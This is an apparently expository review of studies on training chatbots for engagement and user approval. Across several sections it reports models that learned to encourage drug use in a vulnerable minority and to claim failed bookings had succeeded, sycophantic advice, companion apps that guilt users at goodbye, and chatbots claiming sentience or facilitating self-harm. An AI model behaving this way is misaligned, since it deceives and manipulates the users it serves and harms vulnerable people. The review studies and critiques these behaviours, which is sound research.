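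The follow-up provides better evidence that users' behaviour and ratings can disagree. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) gathered about 45,000 pairs and first checked which signals were higher for responses that users had upvoted. They dropped conversation length because it wasn't, trained chatbots on the signals that were, and recruited 80 people to talk to them. The chatbots trained with the two best methods drew more positive reactions, such as laughter and cheerful messages, than the original chatbot. Yet people rated them 12.2 and 11.3 out of 35, compared with 16.0 for the original, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

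Repetition explains much of the drop in ratings. The trained versions repeated a narrow set of remarks that had received good reactions in the data, and their ratings for diversity fell the most. A user may respond warmly to one compliment and still find the fourth dull. A version that Jaques and colleagues trained to avoid repetition scored 15.5, the best of those with a single reward. Sentiment no longer had an advantage over votes as a reward, with scores of 14.4 and 14.5 respectively. These chatbots were weak by current standards, and a modern model has a much wider range of responses, but a reward based on each reaction separately still doesn't measure the responses' cumulative effect.

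### When the reward is a thumbs-up

Rewarding users' ratings instead of their replies has its own dangers, even if it seems to avoid the problem of provocation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated these dangers with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe, on conversations that a simulated user had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

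In one setting, the user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and approves when the chatbot encourages it. In another, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and fails, but the user cannot see the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and reporting that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from a different family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

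A model would be expected to learn to encourage drug use if every user rewarded it for doing so, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding this behavior. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The profiles of the 2% included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on those particular hints.

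A hypothetical example shows how training on user ratings can lead a chatbot to give harmful encouragement to a small minority of users, and why a developer might miss it. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Sound advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users but only 30% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement earns one from 90% of vulnerable users. If the chatbot gives everyone sound advice, the average approval rate is 79.0%. If it gives harmful encouragement to only the vulnerable users, the average rises to 80.2%. Training can still favor the harmful encouragement because approval within the vulnerable group is 60 points higher, but the 1.2-point overall rise would look like noise on a chart of user satisfaction.

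Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the change either. Scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they matched the original model's. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

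These experiments show what training can do when feedback rewards harm, but they don't measure how often real users give such feedback. Language models played the users, and most conversations lasted one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic because users who take a harmful risk always enjoy it and rate the chatbot accordingly. They argue that training can still produce harmful behavior if only a small fraction of real users reward it. That seems plausible for flattery and for failures that users can't see, but less certain for open encouragement of violence or drug use.

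### Predicting when the user will leave

A more recent method rewards continued conversation directly. In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) used conversations between 250,000 players of an online game and its chatbot characters to train a language model to imitate the players, including when they stopped talking. The lengths of the model's conversations correlated at 0.74 with those of real players in the same situations, compared with −0.46 before this training.

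The simulated player then served as the judge of a second model, the chatbot. After each response, Peng and colleagues read off the probability P that the player would end the conversation, and set

reward = 1 − min(2αP, 1)

With α = 1, a response earns 1 if the player is certain to stay and 0 if leaving is at least as likely as staying. α rose gradually during training, so the player became harder to please. To stop the chatbot from favouring immediate reward, the training also simulated several ways the conversation might continue from each response. The response's own reward counted for 30% of its score, and the average reward at the ends of those continuations counted for 70%.

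With simulated players, the average conversation grew 34%, from 3.9 exchanges to 5.2. Five human testers then held 20 conversations with each version, without knowing which version they were using.

| Version | Exchanges, human testers | Engagingness, human testers (1–4) | Engagingness, GPT-5 (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.53 | 2.79 | 3.70 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 4.60 | 2.72 | 3.76 |
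| Peng and colleagues' method | 4.95 | 2.77 | 3.82 |

With people, the increase in length was 9%, about a quarter of the increase in simulation. Even that could be luck. If the testers had the same chance of leaving after every exchange, the standard error of the gap between the first and last rows would be about 0.6 of an exchange, and the gap is 0.42. The testers also found the final version no more engaging than the first, while GPT-5 scored it higher. So this is at most weak evidence that people talked longer, and no evidence that they enjoyed the conversations more. (The testers did score it slightly higher for consistency and diversity.)

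Peng and colleagues knew that such a reward can encourage tricks, including meaningless questions and attempts to hold on to the user. Their instructions to the chatbot forbid "meaningless retention tactics", but also require specific questions, which may themselves draw more replies. To check for side effects, the five testers played users who contradicted themselves, hurled insults, asked for harmful information or spoke of suicide. The trained chatbot handled these at least as well as the earlier versions, with scores close to the maximum of 4. These results are useful evidence about difficult conversations, but they don't show whether the chatbot manipulated ordinary users, became more controversial, or made it harder for them to stop.

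### Learning from what users write next

A developer can also use the content of the user's next message, which often shows why the user is still there. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, such as a complaint that an essay was too short. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction, since people who have what they want often leave. After the fifth exchange, 83% of users' messages asked for another attempt and gave feedback. In data like these, rewarding a chatbot whenever the user replies would often reward answers that the user wanted to correct. However, people mostly came to ChatGPT with tasks, and casual chat may differ.

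Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite each unsatisfactory answer in line with the user's feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also gave it a short summary of each user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations. In a blind comparison by ten people, the trained model's answers beat the original Llama's 72.6% of the time.

The improvement depended on filtering. When Jin and colleagues kept all the rewrites, the model's win rate against ChatGPT's original answers rose by only 2.5 points, with another language model as the judge. When they discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other poor examples, the win rate rose by 23.4 points. They say that users' feedback includes harmful requests and remarks that contradict the user's earlier requests. They also excluded conversations of more than ten exchanges and people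 with more than 100 conversations, so the results provide little evidence about the heaviest users.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite and the reward model. They show the model the user's next message and recompute how likely it would have been to write each word of its earlier answer:

advantage of a word = log(probability knowing the next message / probability without it)

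Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. With the complaint added to its input, the model would assign a lower probability to the words after "YES", so those words get a negative advantage and training makes them rarer. A reply that contains no information about the answer should leave the probabilities almost unchanged. This method therefore doesn't automatically reward the chatbot when a user keeps talking.

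Both groups measured whether training damaged other abilities. After training on 14,000 conversations, Kleine Buening and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model improved slightly on tests of instruction-following, writing and knowledge, while a smaller model lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Jin and colleagues found gains in mathematics and science, but in a separate experiment with simulated users who pointed out errors. They also told the model to stay within safety guidelines when rewriting, whatever the user asked, but they report no test of whether it became more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a risk because both methods teach the model to give users what their feedback asks for. If a user objects to a correct answer, the rewrite may agree with them. Researchers could test for this by training on conversations in which users wrongly dispute facts, then counting how often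 the model accepts the false claim.

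## Randomised experiments on what users like and what it does to them

The training experiments start with a reward and examine the resulting chatbot. Psychologists instead decide how a chatbot will behave, randomly assign people to different versions, and measure both how much people like it and how it affects their judgement, loneliness or wish to stop talking. Most of these experiments last for one conversation, and only a few have followed people for weeks.

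### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied social sycophancy, their term for a chatbot's approval of the user's actions and self-image rather than agreement with a factual claim. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

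Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being one of four such posters and read a reply that either approved of their actions or criticised them. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight exchanges. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

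The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored after the sycophantic version than after the critical one. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7 and all the others from 1 to 7.

| What participants reported | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, label also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I'm willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
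| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| I trust its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| I trust its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. In the live chat, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.75 to −0.22 for willingness to make amends and from 0.33 to 0.88 for asking again. On average, people gave higher ratings to the sycophantic version, even though it left them less willing to make amends. These average effects don't show that the people who liked that version most were also the ones it influenced most.

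Participants consistently but mildly preferred the sycophantic chatbot. Cheng and colleagues report that in the live chat, the sycophantic version raised the stated likelihood of using the chatbot again by 13%, which implies averages of about 4.7 for the critical version and 5.3 for the sycophantic one. Even people whose conduct the chatbot had criticised were generally inclined to use it again.

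Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a letter to the other person. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of letters contained an apology or an admission of fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than filling in a rating scale, although nobody sent the letters.

It is harder to say how much of the effect comes from flattery, because the experiments compared approving replies with critical ones and had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. The critical replies may have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been with no advice.

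Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live chat, so nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case a chatbot instructed to condemn them was giving bad advice and deserved its lower ratings. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because Reddit's readers had already judged them, but participants had no friendship of their own at stake.

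Cheng and colleagues also write that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they measured only intention, by asking people to predict their own behaviour, as Alexa's question about speaking with the bot again did. Every live chat ran for eight exchanges, so its length could not show engagement, and nobody recorded whether participants came back.

### What people rate and what changes their minds

One of the experiments shows that ratings can change without any detectable change in a reply's influence. Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people replies written by a language model, telling some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The human label raised the reply's quality rating by 0.64 points and the likelihood of asking again by 0.67, about as much as sycophancy did in the live chat. It did not significantly affect whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted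 to make amends.

A warm, informal tone didn't alter the participants' judgement of the conflict either. What did seem to matter was whether they saw the adviser as objective. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on those who did, and participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as fair or honest. (The researchers didn't assign people to see the adviser as objective, so this part of the evidence is correlational.)

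*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports a similar pattern in political conversations, based on three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their views in one group and given no special instructions in another. The second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more than those that challenged them, and a short conversation with an agreeable one left them more extreme and more certain in their views.

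A sycophantic chatbot both validates the user and presents only the facts on the user's side, and the third experiment separated the two. The one-sided facts accounted for the change in users' attitudes, while the validation accounted for their enjoyment. A developer who removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts might therefore lower the chatbot's ratings without making it any less likely to push people towards extremes. Restoring the missing facts while keeping a friendly manner would do more good and might lower ratings less.

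Hruschka and Appel (2026) provide some support for that last possibility. In two experiments, 1,035 American adults talked with a chatbot that took the opposing political side. When the chatbot also practised active listening, participants showed more intellectual humility and became more willing to have further conversations with AI or human opponents. The penalty for disagreeing may therefore depend partly on how the chatbot disagrees, and a chatbot instructed to call the user's conduct unjustifiable, as in the live chat above, is probably close to the worst case.

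### Longer messages to a chatbot that disagrees

A 2026 experiment by Hall and Hart in *Computers in Human Behavior* included a measure taken from the conversation. Lee (2026) describes the design in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on why people choose agreeable AI. Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its ordinary settings.

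| Measure | Version that did better |
|---|---|
| Attraction to the chatbot | Validating |
| Enjoyment of the conversation | Validating |
| Wish to use it again | Validating |
| Length of the user's replies | Challenging |
| Depth of the user's reasoning | Challenging |
| How much users felt they had learned | Challenging |

In these conversations, the chatbot that received longer messages was also the one users liked less. Walker and colleagues had expected longer messages from Alexa users to mean greater engagement, and in one sense Hall and Hart agree, since they treat long, detailed replies as a sign that people were thinking harder. But a developer who compared these chatbots on message length would choose the one that users were less keen to use again.

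The most likely reason is that disagreement gives people something to explain. A user told that their feelings are justified can say thanks and stop, while one told that their partner may see things differently has to describe the partner, the argument and what happened last time. Some of that writing may be reflection and some may be self-defence, and researchers can't tell them apart by message length.

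The reported learning calls for caution for a similar reason. Hall and Hart asked people how much they felt they had learned, and effort can itself create that feeling. As Lee points out, the experiment doesn't show that anyone made a better decision about their relationship. It also covered only one kind of problem in one conversation. Over several months, people might come to trust a chatbot that argues with them, or stop using it.

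The chatbot with ordinary settings did about as well as the validating one on attraction and enjoyment, and produced about the same depth of thought. A company can therefore produce these effects without intending to flatter users. Lee connects this with a 2023 Anthropic study in which human raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, favoured answers that matched the user's opinion and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training on such preferences would make an ordinary chatbot more like the validating one. OpenAI said user feedback was part of the reason for a sycophantic update that it withdrew in April 2025.

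Instructions can reduce the tendency. Lee describes a test by de la Rosa and Madisetti at Georgia Tech, who ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%, and adding a step in which the model checked its own answer brought the reduction to 77%. Because the test involved no real users, it can't show how the change would affect ratings, but Hall and Hart's results suggest that they would fall.

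### After the user says goodbye

Companion apps can gain messages without pleasing their users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had GPT play a human user on six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After each companion had replied four times, the researchers sent an ordinary farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the companion's answer. They collected 200 answers from each app.

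Around two in five of the replies to a goodbye tried to keep the user in the conversation. Coders sorted these attempts into six tactics. Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, some pressed for an answer with direct questions, and some ignored the goodbye. These attempts came after only four exchanges.

De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative replies to goodbyes on about 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with a companion chatbot, said goodbye, and received either a manipulative reply or a plain one. The most effective tactic led users to send up to 14 times as many further messages as a plain farewell did. The ratio is so large partly because people normally write almost nothing after saying goodbye. Still, the result is direct evidence that a single reply can prolong a conversation the user had decided to end.

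The extra messages were associated with curiosity and anger, not with enjoyment. Some people wanted to know what the companion had been about to tell them, and others stayed to object. In a final experiment, participants who read manipulative farewells were more inclined to leave the app and speak badly of it, and clingy or coercive replies had the strongest effect. The evidence on curiosity and anger is somewhat weaker than the evidence on messages, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. The final experiment also measured only whether people intended to leave, while the extra messages are actual behaviour.

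Engagement metrics would generally count these farewells as a success. If conversations average 10 exchanges and a new farewell adds two, mean length rises by 20%, and the reply rate also rises. Under Chai's stricter label, with K = 2, an accusing reply counts as engaging if the user sends two messages to protest. A reward model trained on that label could learn to score such replies highly, leading the chatbot to produce more of them even if no developer asked for manipulation.

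The number of messages a user sends after saying goodbye also gives a rough measure of moreishness, in the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because the goodbye marks roughly where the user's real interest ends. Some people will add a message out of politeness, so a developer would do better to compare the average number with the number that follows a plain "good night". Logs already contain the data, so no survey is necessary.

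### Relief from loneliness

Pleasing users and helping them can also go together. In an earlier study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) compared a conversation with an AI companion with other ways of spending the time. The companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with another person did, and more than any of the other activities, such as watching videos. People underestimated how much it would help them.

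The improvement appeared again when De Freitas and colleagues followed users over a week, and it depended especially on whether the companion made people feel heard. People presumably also enjoy feeling heard, so a chatbot that listens well may both raise ratings and reduce loneliness. The sycophantic advice is harmful when the user needs to hear something unwelcome, which may not be true of someone who is lonely.

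People underestimated the benefit, so their expectations of a chatbot can also be too low. If a developer asked prospective users whether a companion chatbot would help them, their answers would be more pessimistic than the results justify.

A two-week comparison with real people gave a less favourable result. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) recruited 296 first-semester university students. Some texted every day with "Sam", a chatbot that the researchers had designed using findings on what makes relationships supportive. Others texted with a randomly chosen first-year student, and the rest wrote a short journal entry. Texting with Sam didn't bring the same psychological benefits as texting with the other student, who had no training in support.

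These results are compatible because De Freitas and colleagues' comparison of activities measured loneliness before and after a conversation, while Li, Folk and colleagues studied loneliness over time. A chatbot can make an evening less lonely without changing how lonely the next one will be. Another new student can do more, for instance by suggesting lunch or having the same worries. A rating at the end of a conversation with a chatbot would capture the immediate relief, but not what the user missed by not talking to another student.

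### Four weeks with an assigned chatbot

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, about 11 per person per day. The researchers varied the form of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and the kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or whatever the participant chose). They used standard questionnaires to measure loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

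The researchers detected no significant effect of the assigned versions on any of the four outcomes, even though both people and chatbots talked differently across the groups. Participants who chose to use the chatbot for longer tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, to report more problematic use, and to spend less time with other people.

Only the comparison between assigned versions is experimental. The researchers didn't randomly assign how long participants chatted, so the people who talked longest may have differed from the start. A lonely person, for example, has more reason to talk to a chatbot and more free time to do it. Adjusting for initial loneliness helps, but it can't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that makes a participant both feel worse and chat more. To find out whether the time itself does harm, researchers would have to assign it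 randomly, for example by giving a random half of the participants a daily limit.

The trial found no significant difference between versions, which makes large effects unlikely, but it could have missed small ones. Each version had about 327 users, so a comparison of two versions has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.15 standard deviations before any statistical adjustment. Small effects can matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Every participant also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether four weeks with one is better or worse than four weeks without.

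Much of the wider evidence has the same weakness. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), a review of chatbot research for the state's lawmakers, found little scientific evidence of a population-wide causal link between design features and emotional harm, though it noted a growing number of studies in which chatbot use and harm are correlated. Long hours of use are therefore a reason for developers to look more closely at a user's wellbeing, but they don't by themselves show that the chatbot has damaged it.

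### Liking and wanting over a month

Ratings and engagement might also agree at first and diverge later. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the pull to have it again. Someone can keep wanting cigarettes after they have stopped enjoying them. If chatbots work in a similar way, people would keep returning while their ratings fell, and an experiment with only one conversation would not detect this.

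In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, from cold and formal to warm and personal. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern added to a language model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction, rather than with different instructions. Adding the whole vector to Llama-3.1-70B (λ = +1) made the model as relationship-seeking as the trial allowed, subtracting it (λ = −1) made the model avoid relationships, and λ = 0 left it unchanged. Two settings in between brought the number of doses to five.

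Their four-week trial included 2,028 British adults, selected to match the census, with about 400 at each dose. Participants talked with their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, some about emotional subjects and some about politics. Only some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations.

The chatbot's appeal and people's attachment to it were both highest at a moderate dose of warmth, so better ratings for a slightly warmer version don't mean that a much warmer one would do better still. Over the month, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking chatbots less but still showed signs of wanting them. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' emotional and social health from the conversations.

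This complicates the prediction from Kleinberg and colleagues' model that return visits are a better guide than conversation length. If people can want a chatbot they no longer much like, then opening the app may itself be impulsive, and retention loses some of its advantage over conversation length. Chai's thirty-day test, for example, would count a user who had merely got used to the app as a success, just like one who still enjoyed it.

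The trial can't show how often this happens in practice. Kirk and colleagues set the schedule, so the number of conversations doesn't show how much participants would have chosen to talk. Participants also chatted for only 100 to 200 minutes each over the month, whereas some users in Chai's logs had conversations of thousands of messages. Heavier use might strengthen people's desire to talk to the chatbot, or they might tire of it and leave.

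Persistent wanting is also not the same as addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with chatbots and robots. The reviewers concluded that these bonds can mean a lot to people, but that the studies do not demonstrate either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. People's involvement varied widely. A pull much weaker than addiction would still be enough to make ratings and retention disagree, because a user counts as retained after one visit on the right day, whatever they think of the conversation. A company could check for this by asking a random sample of its returning users, in their first week and again in their fifth, how much they had enjoyed their last chat.

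## Conversation logs from deployed assistants

Logs from products in ordinary use record how long people chose to talk and which conversations they chose to rate, whereas Kirk and colleagues decided when their participants would talk to a chatbot and for how long. However, nobody randomly assigned the users in these logs to different chatbots, so most comparisons between their conversations are only correlational. Researchers outside AI companies also struggle to get good logs. According to Anthropic, they can use the companies' published analyses, which often address the companies' own questions, or public datasets, which lean towards casual use.

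### Chats with people who became deluded

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined chat logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers looked for volunteers through a social media site, public announcements and word of mouth. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. Some participants had already appeared in prominent news stories. The researchers excluded logs that weren't in English, were hard to read, or showed no sign of delusions.

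The remaining logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was 82 and the longest had 5,067. Two participants' logs account for almost half of the messages. Nine of the 19 participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine discussed whether the chatbot was sentient. The model was GPT-4o for 81% of the messages where the researchers could identify it.

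After reading samples of the logs, the team wrote definitions and examples for 28 kinds of message, which they called codes. One code covers users who express romantic interest in the chatbot, and another covers chatbots that claim or imply that they have feelings or consciousness. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then processed each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. Most codes applied if they scored at least 7, but those about self-harm and violence, and a few others, needed at least 9.

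To check these labels, three members of the team judged each of 560 test cases. Gemini agreed with the majority 78% of the time, but it applied codes too often. In the randomly chosen test messages, the reviewers confirmed only 19 of its 49 positive labels, so the totals for many codes are probably too high. Labels for romance and sentience were more accurate. Reviewers confirmed 11 of 12 labels for romantic interest from the chatbot, 9 of 12 for romantic interest from the user, and 13 of 14 for false claims of sentience. They confirmed only 4 of 13 labels for messages that gave the user or their ideas grand significance.

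The chatbots praised or encouraged users in about 65% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times the usual, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual.

Several of these participants would rank among a product's most engaged users by message count. One of them died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. When participants expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

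### Romance and conversation length

Moore and colleagues also tested which kinds of message came before long stretches of conversation. For each code, they fitted the regression

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the code applies, otherwise 0) + β₂ × f + error

where f is the fraction of the conversation completed so far. Raising e to the power β₁ gives the ratio of remaining lengths for messages with and without the code at the same relative position. For romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the ratio was above 2. For a chatbot's false claims about its own sentience, it was above 1.5.

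The regression shows that romantic messages tend to occur in conversations that are about twice as long overall. It can't establish that conversations grow longer after such messages, because it holds fixed the fraction f of the conversation that has passed when a message occurs. A conversation with N messages in total has N(1 − f) remaining at that point, so once f is fixed, the number remaining varies only with N. Romantic messages might occur in longer conversations because romance prolongs a conversation or because romance takes a long time to develop.

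If no user declared love before message 100, and declaring it had no effect on when users left, a declaration would still predict a longer remaining conversation, because declarations would occur only in long conversations. A declaration halfway through a 300-message conversation has 150 messages after it, while an ordinary remark halfway through a 14-message conversation has seven.

Differences between people could also produce the result. The regression compares messages across participants as well as within them, so a participant who talks for thousands of messages and treats the chatbot as a partner raises the coefficient for romance. Moore and colleagues accounted for the correlation among each participant's messages when they calculated the margins of error, but this doesn't remove the differences between participants. A fairer test would compare the same person's conversations by counting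 how many messages followed, say, message 50 when it was romantic and when it wasn't. A correlation could still appear if the person was in an affectionate mood on evenings when they had more time to chat, so only an experiment could settle the question. In an experiment on farewells, De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot's emotional appeals can prolong a conversation, at least for a few messages.

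Everyone in the sample had reported harm, or a relative had done so for them, and everyone's log showed signs of delusion. The study therefore also can't show how common such conversations are, or whether people who have long romantic chats with a chatbot usually come to harm. Moore and colleagues warn against using their codes to identify delusional users, because many of the behaviours also occur in harmless conversations. A comparison group of equally heavy users who report no harm would help show which behaviours are specific to the harmful cases.

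### Conversations that users like at the time

Sharma and colleagues, whose finding about thumbs-up rates was discussed earlier, started from ordinary conversations instead of known cases of harm. They used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation might disempower the user. Claude might distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion. It might replace the user's values with its own by ruling on who is right in a quarrel. Or it might take over the user's actions by writing messages that the user sends word for word to a partner.

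A conversation had disempowerment "potential" if it could lead to one of these outcomes. The researchers also looked for signs that the outcome had occurred, such as a user who reported acting on a false belief or regretted sending a message. To study ratings, they took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table gives the frequencies from Anthropic's summary of the study and compares thumbs-up rates with the average for all rated conversations.

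| What Claude might distort | Severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. The rate of moderate or severe potential was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and below 1% in those about software. This difference between subjects can't explain the high ratings, because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern of ratings within every subject area.

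When Claude told users whether they were wrong or what to write, they had usually asked it to, and they seldom objected to its answers. A high rating in such a case may mean only that Claude did as the user asked. The researchers acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an assistant, and that this wouldn't necessarily harm them.

The columns cover different sets of conversations, and no one was asked to rate the same conversation twice, so the lower ratings in the last column suggest, but don't show, that people change their minds after acting on Claude's advice. The evidence that a user had acted was often an expression of regret, as when someone returned to say of a message Claude had drafted, "it wasn't me". Selecting conversations partly for complaints would lower their average rating even if most people who followed Claude's advice were satisfied. The group also leaves out people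 who regretted a message but never came back to say so. Asking a random sample of users to rate their advice again a week later would measure any change directly.

The result for false beliefs doesn't have this problem, because most of those users expressed no regret. They appeared to act on beliefs that Claude had encouraged, sometimes by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and still rated the conversations well. A second rating wouldn't reveal the harm to people who remain convinced, so a developer would also need to check whether the assistant's claims were true.

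Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Claude's behaviour may not have got worse. As an assistant makes fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to press thumbs-down over a failed task, so a larger share of the remaining ratings comes from personal conversations. Anthropic also suggests that people may have become more willing to discuss sensitive subjects with Claude.

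Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and had the reward model choose among the answers by best-of-N selection. Anthropic had trained the reward model to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and using it barely changed the share of disempowering replies. It was therefore probably a better guide than users' raw ratings would have been, but it didn't prevent disempowering replies. The classifier used to label the replies was noisy, which may have hidden a small effect.

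Anthropic's safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time, so they can miss a pattern that builds over a long conversation. Tests that send a model a single message with no history have a similar weakness. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models context from two weeks of real use by 38 people. The models tended to agree with users more with this context, although the effect varied by model and type of context. A chatbot that passes a one-message test for sycophancy may therefore still flatter someone who has used it for months.

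### Feedback in users' own messages

Few people press a rating button, but many explain in their next message what was wrong with the last answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) checked every user message after the first for feedback in 109 conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena. Later in the conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, including corrections, complaints and rephrased requests, and praise was rare.

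The praise was also a poor measure of quality. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for complying with improper requests. In the Chatbot Arena data, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its safety rules. Training a chatbot to repeat whatever earned praise could therefore make it less safe.

Finding the feedback automatically is difficult too. With improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Two people labelling the same conversations agreed with each other much more closely.

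Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, and trained another model on the rewrites. Using the content of the complaints improved results on a test of short questions, but not on one with longer, more complex requests. They also compared the rewrites with answers that the stronger model had written from scratch, without seeing the complaint. A reward model preferred the rewrites in 19% of comparisons when it saw only the original request, and in 48% when it also saw the complaint. For example, if a user asks for a chart and then asks for a label on the vertical axis, a reward model that sees only the first message has no basis for rewarding the label.

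Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that using language models as judges makes user feedback look less useful than it is. They deliberately added errors to good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and asked models to improve the answers with or without feedback about the error. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. For cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the error, they asked a strong language model which version was better. It picked the corrected version 80.9% of the time for the small model's answers, but only 54.6% for the large model's.

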